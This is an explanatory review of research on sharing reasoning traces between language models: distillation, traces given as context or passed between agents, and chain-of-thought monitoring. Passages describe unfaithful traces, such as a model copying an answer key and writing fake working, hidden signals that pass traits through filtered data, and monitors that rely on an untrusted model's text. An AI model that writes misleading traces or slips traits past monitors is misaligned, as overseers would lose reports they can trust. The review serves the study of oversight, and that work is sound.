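# Sharing reasoning traces between AI models: what carries over and what it means for oversight

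## What is a reasoning trace, and how does it pass from one model to another?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before answering, and most of the leading AI systems of 2026 work this way. Other models now learn from these traces, base answers on them, act on them, or search them for signs of misbehaviour.

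Each of these uses can pass on more than an answer. Mistakes in one model's reasoning can appear in another model's output, as can its writing habits. When one model checks another by reading its traces, the check depends on text written by the model being checked.

### How a model writes a trace

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. If $x$ is the question and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tokens of the trace and answer, the probability of the whole output is a product:

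$$p_\theta(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{n} p_\theta(t_j \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. Every token depends on all the tokens before it. (A few models are exceptions. DiffusionGemma, the subject of *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), refines many tokens at once.)

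Take the question "What is 17 × 24?" and an invented trace for it:

> Split 24 into 20 and 4. 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. So 340 + 68 = 408. Wait, let me check this another way. 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, and 240 + 168 = 408. Both ways agree.

The model then answers "408". When it reaches the sum 340 + 68, both numbers are already in the text, so it only has to add them. If it had written 58 instead of 68, everything after that point would have depended on the 58, and the model would probably have gotten 398, at least until the check.

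Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model can depend on this text to reach its answer. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. A result from the top layers can reach the bottom layers only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. Any long enough chain of successive steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Multiplying 17 by 24 doesn't require this, since a current model could give 408 straight away. On easy questions like this one, the model writes a trace it doesn't need, and it may have computed the answer before the first word.

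Models learn to write reasoning traces through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. The company rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, for giving a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between two tags, but did not grade the reasoning steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew steadily longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the traces more readable but slightly lowered performance. So the text that most helps the model writing it is not quite the easiest to read, but it is close enough that other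 models can make good use of it.

### Four routes

Anyone who has a trace can give it to another model, but not every user has one. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries. There are four main ways to pass on a trace, and any of them would work for the multiplication trace.

A reasoning trace can become training data. A developer puts the question, the trace and the answer into a file with many thousands of others and trains a second model to reproduce them. The model that wrote the traces is the teacher and the model in training is the student. When a user later asks the student for a different product, such as 23 × 36, it will tend to split one of the factors, add up the parts, write "Wait" and check, as the teacher did for 17 × 24.

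A trace can be given to another model as context, alongside the question. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, call the model that writes the trace the provider and the model that gets it the receiver. If the receiver gets the full trace for 17 × 24, it can copy the answer, 408. If the researcher cuts the trace off after "17 × 20 = 340", the receiver must finish the calculation itself.

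A trace can also be a message between agents, which are models that carry out tasks through actions such as searching, running code or writing to one another. Suppose one agent calculates the total price of 17 chairs at 24 euros each and sends its reasoning to a second agent, which writes the invoice. The second agent has not been asked to do the multiplication, so it treats the total of 408 euros as a fact about the order. A third agent may then pay the invoice without seeing the calculation.

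Lastly, a trace can be evidence about the model that produced it. Korbak and colleagues define a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's trace together with other relevant information and flags whatever looks suspicious or harmful, so that the developer can block the response, replace it or look closer. If the trace had opened with "the answer key in the test folder gives 408, so I need steps that lead there", the monitor should flag it even though the answer is right.

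### Reading a trace and training on it

Receivers, agents and monitors read the trace, and only the student trains on it. Most of what follows depends on this difference.

A model that reads the trace draws its answer from $p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{trace})$. The trace changes the model's input but not its parameters, $\theta$. A bad trace can make that answer worse, and later answers too if agents pass the result along, but the model behaves as it did before once the text is out of its context.

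Training on traces changes $\theta$, and with it everything the model does later, on questions that have nothing to do with the traces. The usual name for this is distillation: training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model learns to predict given example texts token by token. For $N$ examples, where example $i$ has the question $x_i$ and the teacher's tokens $t_{i,1},\dots,t_{i,n_i}$, training lowers this loss:

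$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \log p_\theta(t_{i,j}\mid x_i, t_{i,1},\dots,t_{i,j-1})$$

At each point in the teacher's text, the student gives some probability to the token the teacher wrote. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, write it as the negative log-probability of the trace and answer together, given the question. The sum leaves out the question's tokens, as in the training set-up of *Compress-Distill* (2026).

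A token to which the student already gives a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. If the student is already good at arithmetic, it gives 340 a high probability after "17 × 20 =" and has little to learn there. After the first "408" it would have stopped, so it gives "Wait" a low probability. Training on this trace therefore mostly teaches the student to check its work, and teaches it little about multiplication. The loss doesn't depend on whether a token is correct, so if the teacher had written "17 × 4 = 58", training would have pushed the student towards 58 as strongly as towards any other equally unlikely token.

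The researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of his course on post-training, derives what the loss aims at. Write $q$ for the teacher's distribution over texts and $p$ for the student's. The expected loss on text from the teacher is the cross-entropy

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, the teacher's entropy, depends only on the teacher, so training can lower only the second, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. The second term grows steeply when the teacher often writes something that the student almost never would. Fine-tuning on traces therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's whole way of writing, including its quirks. A developer can avoid some of this by giving the student problems without traces. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) contrasts fine-tuning, which enforces the teacher's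 exact trace, with reinforcement learning on problems that the teacher wrote, where the student works out its own reasoning and does not directly copy the teacher's style.

How much traces add to bare answers depends on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 3.43% of the school word problems in the GSM8K test after training on questions and answers alone, and between 51.75% and 54.78% after training on traces from three commercial models. The gain was far smaller on the harder MATH test, where the model solved 11.25% of problems after training without traces and between 12.09% and 16.33% after training with them.

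Reading and training can also overlap, because a developer can train the effect of reading into the weights. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how the company Cursor does this with its coding model Composer 2.5. Cursor inserts a hint into the context, observes how the hint shifts the model's token probabilities, and trains the model to produce the shifted probabilities without the hint.

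### How trace distillation became common

In January 2025 DeepSeek released six smaller models along with R1. It made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing models on 804,745 examples, which averaged 5,355 tokens. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code, and the rest were general tasks such as writing and factual questions. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several traces from an intermediate version of R1, kept only the correct ones, and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Removing training examples that have an unwanted property is called filtering.

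The students came from two other model families, Qwen and Llama, so they did not share a base model with their teacher. A base model is the pretrained network that a developer fine-tunes, and two models share one if they start from the same weights. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the students, but the one with 32 billion parameters still solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of the same size, that model solved 47.0%. At that scale, copying a strong model's traces worked much better than learning to reason by trial and error.

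Public trace collections grew quickly after that. Lambert puts OpenThoughts 3, an open dataset from 2025, at 1.2 million prompts and roughly 10 billion tokens. *The distillation panic*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects in May 2026, calls distillation in general an industry standard. It describes Nvidia's Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the research institute Ai2's Olmo models as distilled from a mix of open and closed ones. It also quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" in court when asked whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI.

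These accounts from people in the field all describe the practice as nearly universal, though they are not a systematic count. It seems to be contributing less to the final model, however. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that fine-tuning on another model's traces, typically for around a million prompts, now mainly seeds reasoning behaviour, and that a growing share of performance comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. Hugging Face reports that several large models of 2026, including DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and its teachers score every token. The student therefore learns from the teachers' scores on its own traces.

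### What else comes across

Cross-model contamination occurs when one model passes an unwanted error, habit or signal to another through text. It takes four forms, which differ in how easily a reader can spot them.

Errors are the easiest thing to spot in a reasoning trace. An error is a false statement or a wrong step, such as "17 × 4 = 58", which anyone who can do the arithmetic can find by reading a single trace.

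A trace's style includes its length, stock phrases, layout, and how often the model goes back to check its work. No single trace need contain an error. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a clear case of students picking up a teacher's style without its skill. The median trace was 3,764 tokens for the model Kimi-K3 and 4,109 for its students. For Qwen3.8-2.4T, it was 7,850 tokens, and for its students 7,626. Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher on the benchmark, but it produced the weakest student.

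A trait is a measurable tendency of a model, such as favouring a certain animal or doubting today's date. Traits sometimes show in the text of a reasoning trace. For example, a teacher model that favours owls might turn 17 × 24 into a problem about 17 owls in each of 24 trees, and a filter could remove every trace that mentions an owl. Traits also appear outside experiments. Some Chinese models tend to introduce themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs.

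Hidden signals are one way for a trait to reach the student. They are patterns in the text that carry the trait although no reader can see it there. If a preference for owls passed this way, every trace would look as ordinary as the multiplication above, and the student would still come to prefer owls. Filtering by content would not help, because the traces would contain nothing about owls to filter out.

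Faithfulness is how well a trace reflects what actually caused the model's answer. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they infer it from behaviour, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict some property of a model's behaviour from its trace and actions. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts a definition based on the reader, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". If a model copies 408 from an answer key and then writes out the multiplication as though it had calculated the answer, the trace is unfaithful. If the trace also mentions the key, a monitor can still detect the copying.

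A trusted monitor is a model that developers rely on to check an untrusted model, which might mislead. The monitor is often the less capable of the two. Like any model reading another's output, it takes the untrusted model's text into its context, and its verdict depends on that text.

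## Does a second model reach the same answer from a borrowed trace?

A model given another model's complete reasoning trace usually reaches that model's answer. This helps when the model that wrote the trace is the better of the two and hurts when it is the worse. Final answers alone don't show why the answers match, because the receiving model may have copied an answer stated in the trace, continued an unfinished calculation, or already known the answer.

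### Same answer, right or wrong

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) swapped traces among five reasoning models ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They placed one model's trace between the tags that enclose another model's reasoning, as though the second model had written it, and had the second model go straight to its answer. They also tested each model with its own trace and with nothing between the tags.

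A trace usually states its answer somewhere, so a receiver could do well just by repeating it. Pal and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, delete every sentence that declared the answer and keep the rest word for word. The remaining sentences can still contain most of the calculation. In the trace for 17 × 24, deleting the sentences that contain 408 would still leave 340 and 68, which the receiver would only have to add.

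They then measured accuracy and consistency. Here $r_i(x,z)$ is the answer model $i$ gives to question $x$ after reading trace $z$, and $a$ is the correct answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which $r_i(x,z)=a$. Consistency is the share on which two models give the same answer after reading the same trace, $r_i(x,z)=r_j(x,z)$, averaged over pairs of models. Two models that give the same wrong answer therefore count as consistent.

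The main test used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, each of which gives a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value. Sharing a trace raised consistency from a baseline of 25% to 66%. By comparison, when a single model wrote its trace twice, once always taking the most probable token and once sampling, its two answers matched on only 20% to about 50% of the questions. Sharing a trace helped less on Instruction Induction, where a model sees five input-output pairs and has to describe the rule behind them. Consistency there rose from 54% to 62%.

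Accuracy on MedCalc-Bench depended heavily on which model wrote the trace. The table shows part of the results, with stated answers removed from the traces. Each column is a model that received the traces.

| Trace | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| The receiver's own | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
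| From Nemotron 1.5B | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| From GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| From QwQ-32B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 43 of the 100 questions correctly with its own traces, 45 with no trace, and 24 with traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The borrowed traces therefore made it miss at least 21 questions that it could answer without reasoning. The Nemotron model, by contrast, improved from 14 correct answers to 34 when it read QwQ-32B's traces, close to QwQ-32B's own score of 38.

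With the stated answers left in, the Nemotron model reached 41, the same as QwQ-32B. Copying the answer accounts for some of the improvement, but most of it remained when the answers were deleted. These gaps are much larger than the four or five points that could easily be chance on 100 questions.

### Copying, continuing or already knowing

A receiver can agree with the provider without using its trace. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) tested four providers and seven receivers. Receivers matched the provider's conclusion on 96.6% of the school word problems in GSM8K and on 80.5% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The receivers can hardly have reached the word-problem answers on their own. The smallest, Gemma2-2B, solved only 40 of 833 without a trace, but with one it reached the provider's conclusion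 about 96% of the time. On the everyday questions it solved 457 of 602 unaided, so it would have agreed with a good provider on many of them without the trace.

Even on the word problems, it is unclear how much of the providers' reasoning the receivers used. The prompt required each provider to end by stating its answer, so a receiver could give the same answer just by reading that line.

Cheng and colleagues separated these possibilities by looking at when a receiver first gets the answer right as it sees more of the trace. Three providers solved problems from AIME, MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic. AIME is a school mathematics competition, and the problems came from 2024 to 2026. MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions that draw on academic knowledge. In ZebraLogic puzzles, clues determine who lives in which house and with which attributes, and the answer is the whole grid. The researchers cut each trace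 into ten pieces of similar length. They then gave four weaker receivers the question with no trace, with the first piece, with the first two, and so on up to the complete trace.

At each stage, the receiver either had to answer from the text it was given or could continue the reasoning first. The researchers forced an immediate answer by closing the reasoning section and starting the answer with words such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is". They left the section open when the receiver was allowed to continue.

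With complete traces, receivers nearly matched the provider's accuracy under both methods. Averaged over all pairs, they came within 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. The weakest receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, solves only 15.6% of the AIME problems and 8.1% of the ZebraLogic puzzles on its own. From these figures alone, the small models would seem to have followed the larger models' reasoning.

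On AIME, the results from partial traces indicate that the receivers were copying the answer from the trace. Cheng and colleagues define answer leakage as the earliest point at which the trace explicitly states the correct final answer. When receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after that point. As the trace grew, all four receivers also improved at nearly the same rate, although they differ widely in ability.

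When receivers could continue reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers on AIME came before the trace had stated the answer, so they cannot have copied these. This figure and the earlier percentage are both approximate, because the researchers found where a trace stated the answer by searching for the correct number, and a number like 25 can appear earlier as an intermediate result. This error would place the stated answer too early, which makes the earlier percentage somewhat too high and the 88.1% too low.

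The second figure also doesn't show whether the trace helped, since a receiver might have solved some of those problems alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore examined 494 cases in which the receiver failed without a trace but succeeded with part of one, cut off before the answer appeared. Evidently, then, a receiver can build on another model's unfinished work. In 235 cases the partial trace mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to divide the problem into cases. In 234 it supplied concrete progress, such as an intermediate result, and 25 were unclear. The even split is only a rough estimate, because a language model sorted the cases and the researchers agreed with it on 42 of the 50 they checked.

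On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the trace had stated the answer. The receivers differed in accuracy before they had seen any of the trace, and their ranking mostly stayed the same until near its end. This fits a test of knowledge, where a receiver that knows the relevant chemistry can pick the right option with little help. It also makes it hard to tell what the trace contributed.

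ZebraLogic is harder to classify because an answer with many parts can appear in the trace gradually. Of the first correct forced answers, 40.1% came before the full grid had appeared in the trace. But by then the trace contained, on average, 82.8% of the grid's entries, so the receivers were copying most of the solution and filling in the rest. When they could continue reasoning, they first succeeded with only 37.7% of the entries in the trace.

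The multiplication example shows how the three explanations differ. A receiver that cannot multiply and has to answer immediately can get 408 only from the trace. If it may keep writing, "17 × 20 = 340" can serve as a scaffold, meaning partial work from which it can finish the calculation. A receiver that can produce the product without the trace will answer 408 unless the trace misleads it. A test that gives every receiver the complete trace and counts matching answers will score all of them the same.

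Other evidence suggests that the end of the trace decides the answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, swapped traces among seven reasoning models on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. They measured how much of the variation in accuracy came from the choice of trace and how much from the choice of receiving model. The choice of trace explained about 99% of the variation when the trace was complete, but between 44% and 84%, depending on the dataset, when the last tenth was removed.

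A borrowed trace largely determines the receiver's first choice but has little effect on how it ranks the other options. One hundred people had labelled each question, often disagreeing, so Chen and colleagues could compare how models and people ranked all the options. On the two datasets with three options, the choice of receiver explained 71% and 82% of the variation in how closely the models' rankings matched people's. Chen and colleagues suggest that traces have this uneven effect because they tend to end with an explicit conclusion but only indirectly indicate how plausible the alternatives are.

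### Which traces transfer best

Traces may also work better between related models. In *CoT-X*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested all 64 pairings of eight models, four from DeepSeek-R1 and four from Qwen3, on 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. A summariser first shortened each trace to between 64 and 1,024 tokens. Transfer was stronger within a family than between families, and DeepSeek-R1 traces worked better for Qwen3 receivers than Qwen3 traces did for DeepSeek-R1 receivers. The researchers suggest that models from the same family write and use reasoning in more compatible formats.

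The asymmetry may have more to do with how well the receivers could answer the questions unaided. On its own, the DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters scored 23.2% on the Japanese questions, where guessing gives 20%. Qwen3-8B scored more than 40 points higher, so a Qwen3 receiver would probably do better than a DeepSeek-R1 receiver with almost any trace. The two families are also related, since DeepSeek made its models of these sizes by fine-tuning earlier Qwen models.

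Answer leakage probably also explains some of the study's gain from summarising traces. With a 64-token limit, receivers averaged 52% accuracy when given a summary and 37% when given the first 64 tokens of the original trace. The summary was designed to keep the conclusion and the key evidence, while the opening of a long trace seldom contains a conclusion.

A model's accuracy is only weakly related to how much its traces help other models, and if anything the relation is negative. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave partial traces from 12 reasoning models to two small models that had no special training in reasoning. They scored each reasoning model by the small models' average accuracy across all lengths of the partial trace, using only problems that the reasoning models had solved. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate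 reasoning model, at 81%, but came 11th of 12 on this score. OpenReasoning-32B came second, although its own accuracy was only 58%.

More accurate providers tended to produce less helpful traces (correlation −0.39), but there were large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both among the four most accurate providers, ranked first and third for helpfulness. The ranking stayed much the same when Roytburg and colleagues left out every partial trace that already contained the answer (average correlation 0.84), so it does not merely reflect how early each model states its answer. Longer traces tended to help more, perhaps because terse ones skip steps that only a strong model can supply for itself.

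Length may also explain why these results differ from those of Pal and colleagues, who found GPT-OSS-20B's traces among the most useful. They gave receivers the complete trace except for its stated answers, and all their receivers were reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning changes how traces transfer, though not always for the better. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench, rewarding correct answers, and gave traces from before and after training to the same five receivers. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, training raised the model's own accuracy from 0.12 to 0.45, the receivers' accuracy with its traces from 0.25 to 0.44, and the receivers' consistency from 0.25 to 0.46.

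Training a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters made its traces lead the five receivers to a common answer much more often, raising their consistency from 0.11 to 0.39. Their accuracy did not improve. It went from 0.30 to 0.29, which is also their average with no trace.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) tested a model's traces over the course of its training by cutting them off after 70% of their length and having a smaller model finish them. Late in ordinary reinforcement learning, the smaller model's accuracy fell clearly, while the accuracy of the model being trained held steady. The reward depends only on whether the model itself reaches the right answer, so it doesn't penalize reasoning that is harder for other models to continue.

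Lee and colleagues then added a second reward, which the model earned when the smaller model completed its cut-off trace correctly. With this reward, the traces transferred better at every cut-off point they tested, and the trained model itself scored 14.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 11.6% with ordinary training. In one case, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did worse with the added reward, averaging 45.0% on a mathematics test against 50.0% without it, although it did better when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. Models can evidently be trained to write traces that transfer, but developers who want this probably have to reward it directly.

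### Why agreement is weak evidence of truth

When several models read the same trace and give the same answer, their agreement does not confirm that the answer is correct. In Pal and colleagues' results, consistency on MedCalc-Bench reached 66%, but no shared trace gave the five models an average accuracy above 41%. On average, two models can both be right on at most 41% of the questions, so in at least a quarter of all comparisons, both models gave the same wrong answer.

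Agreement is good evidence when models work independently, because they have many ways to be wrong and only one to be right. Suppose that two models each answer 40% of questions correctly, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. If they work independently, the chance that an answer they agree on is correct is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.4}{0.4\times0.4+0.6\times0.6\times0.1}=\frac{0.16}{0.196}\approx 0.82$$

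Now suppose both receivers read a trace from a provider that is right 40% of the time, and both copy its answer. They agree on every question but are still right only 40% of the time, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the provider's own answer. Real receivers fall between these two cases, and the more they copy, the closer they come to the second.

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that agreement on wrong answers is stronger evidence of transfer than agreement on right ones. Two models that are both right may each have known the answer, but if they make the same mistake, the second probably got it from the trace. This kind of agreement is a good measure of the trace's influence, but not of whether the answer is correct.

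To test whether agreement is useful in practice, Cheng and colleagues simulated a system that stops the provider as soon as several receivers give the same answer from a partial trace, and then uses that answer. On AIME, with two receivers that had to answer immediately, this saved about half of the provider's reasoning, but accuracy fell 27 percentage points below the provider's own. Requiring four receivers to agree at two successive stages eliminated the loss, but the system then used 82% of the trace, and 92% of the agreements came after the trace had stated the correct answer. The stricter rule mostly worked by waiting for the provider to finish. Agreement under this rule could show that the provider had reached an answer, but gave little independent evidence that the answer was correct.

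Human readers may not be a much better check. Pal and colleagues asked 15 researchers in computer science and healthcare to rate how clear and easy to follow the traces were. The ratings were more closely related to consistency between models than to accuracy. The study compared only four ways of producing a trace, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people and models may respond to the same persuasive qualities.

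A second model's answer is better evidence if the model solves the problem before seeing the trace. The same applies to a monitor's judgment of the reasoning it reads. Even then, the two models may share a bias from similar training that would lead them to make the same mistake independently.

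## Can a model recover from another model's bad reasoning, or build on its good reasoning?

Reasoning models usually recover from a single wrong or irrelevant step, but a longer distraction can make a strong model fail problems that it otherwise always solves. Good reasoning from a stronger model helps surprisingly little when the problem is well beyond the receiving model's own ability.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) calls these two abilities recoverability and guidability. Recoverability is how often a model still reaches the right answer after misleading text enters its reasoning. Guidability is how often a model solves a problem that it can't reliably solve alone, when it is given correct but unfinished reasoning from a stronger model. Li and Goyal tested 15 open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

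### Recovering from a distraction

To test recoverability, Li and Goyal took a problem that the model had already solved and kept the first 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its trace. They added the words "Wait. Let me think", followed by the first fifth of the same model's trace for a different question, and had the model continue from there. In the multiplication example, the trace might switch after "17 × 20 = 340" to calculating the area of a triangle. A model that continues with the triangle will get the wrong answer.

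The distracting text is therefore the model's own reasoning, and its only flaw may be that it is about another question. Li and Goyal repeated the test with distractions from five other models. Scores changed by less than five points for every model but one, so the source of the distraction seems to matter little.

On 200 mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. In coding, the average across 14 models was 59.1%. The table gives some of the mathematics results, in per cent. Solo accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks.

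| Model | Solo accuracy | Recovery, all positions | Recovery, distraction at the start | The same, with the first paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 58.0 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 | 75.0 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 55.0 |

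AM-Thinking-32B was the best of the 15 models at solving mathematics problems alone, but it recovered from another model's bad reasoning only a third of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller and weaker model, almost always recovered. A developer who chose between the two on benchmark scores would pick the one that recovers much less often.

Distractions did the most harm at the very start of a trace. Average recovery across the 15 models was 56% there, compared with 77% when the distraction came a fifth of the way in. Models tend to open a trace by restating the question, which does little to solve it, but Li and Goyal suggest that the restatement anchors the reasoning that follows. The question is still in the prompt, but a trace that opens with a distraction contains no reasoning about the right question for the model to return to.

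To check this, they kept the first paragraph of the original trace before the distraction, and average recovery from distractions at the start rose to about 85%. That supports their explanation, but something else may also have differed between the two runs, because scores changed at later positions too, where the trace should already have included the first paragraph. AM-Thinking-32B rose from 41% to 75% when the distraction came 60% of the way through the trace, and Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 95.5% to 66% when it came 80% of the way through.

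von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found much better recovery. They interrupted the traces of nine open models with one of seven changes, including a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of some reasoning on an unrelated topic. Every model had solved all the problems, which came from mathematics, science and logic. A model passed on a problem if at least five of eight continuations were correct, and most models passed nearly always.

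The difference probably comes from the distractions. Most in the second study were a single step long, while Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a whole trace. In the middle of a mathematics problem, a paragraph on bias in machine learning is also easier to spot than a paragraph on another mathematics problem.

Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. After an interruption, the models in von Recum and colleagues' study often wrote something like "Wait" and returned to the problem. When the researchers had another model reword the trace so far without changing its content, the wording became more assertive. Doubtful sentences in the later reasoning fell to half their normal rate, and accuracy dropped more consistently than under any other change, even though the rewording added nothing false. When the researchers added "Wait" themselves, recovery from unrelated reasoning rose by 20.5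 points after early interruptions on logic problems. For the other six changes, it rose by at most about three points.

### Building on good reasoning

For the guidability test, Li and Goyal chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They placed the first 20, 40, 60 or 80% of a stronger model's trace at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. The stronger models were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B. They excluded five of the 15 models, which had solved too many of the mathematics problems.

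On the mathematics problems that all ten remaining models had failed, no model averaged more than 9.2% across the four lengths of the guide's trace. Even with 80% of the trace, the best result was 14.2%. A guide that had also been the model's teacher in training helped no more than the others.

These shared problems are very hard by design. When Li and Goyal tested each model on its own list of failed problems, guidability was between 19.7% and 35.0%. But 18.6% of the partial traces already contained the correct answer. Given 80% of the guide's trace, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Qwen model solved 43.0% of its problems, although 46.2% of the traces had already reached the answer. Models often rejected a correct derivation and continued with incorrect reasoning.

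Coding scores were higher, up to 47.3% on the shared problems, but the guide's reasoning already contained much of the help. Seven models averaged 47% on their own lists of problems when they could continue that reasoning and 41% when they had to answer immediately.

Li and Goyal argue that the low mathematics scores don't come from an inability to use reasoning in an unfamiliar style, because models given a guide's partial trace on problems they always solve alone still got at least 98% right. This shows that another model's text doesn't disrupt their reasoning, but not that they can use it, since they could have ignored the guide and still solved those problems.

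The results also seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose receivers often completed a provider's unfinished work on AIME problems. However, those receivers got a new attempt each time the trace grew, and the 494 cases of successful help don't show how often help failed. Those cases also include problems that a receiver may have come close to solving alone.

Partial reasoning helps more on an ordinary mix of problems. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had small models without special reasoning training continue other models' partial solutions to the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. Gemma-3-1B solved 36.3% of the problems alone. When it continued solutions by the larger Gemma-3-4B, it solved 41.8% if they were cut off early, 49.9% if they were cut off in the middle and 55.3% if they were cut off late. Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.8% alone, 43.6% after an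 early cut and 63.8% after a late one. Some of the gains from late cuts may come from solutions that had nearly reached the answer.

The gains over solo accuracy don't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning passes more reliably within a model family. Given a Llama-3.1-70B solution cut off late, the small Gemma model gained 5.7 points, while the small Llama model gained only 2.3.

The model that finishes a trace seems to matter more than the one that starts it. In a smaller experiment, von Recum and colleagues switched models 30% of the way through a trace, just after an interruption. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Qwen model succeeded on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own trace and on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% even when it took over from the smaller model.

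### How training affects recovery

Li and Goyal suspected that a teacher model that recovers poorly from bad reasoning passes this weakness on to its student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, using only traces that ended in the correct answer. The three teachers are about equally good at mathematics, but AM-Thinking-32B recovers far less often.

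The students of all three teachers had similar accuracy and guidability. But after 300 training steps, those that learned from AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often than the others, at both sizes. A 7-billion-parameter student showed the same gap throughout training. Selecting training data for correct answers did not filter out the teacher's weakness.

Li and Goyal infer that the weakness lies in the teacher's style of reasoning. That is plausible, but the three sets of traces probably differ in many ways, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of those differences. A researcher could change one feature of the traces at a time and train otherwise identical students on each version. Expressions of doubt would be a natural feature to test first, given what happened when von Recum and colleagues removed them. One group of students could learn from QwQ-32B's traces as written,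 and another from the same traces with the expressions of doubt removed.

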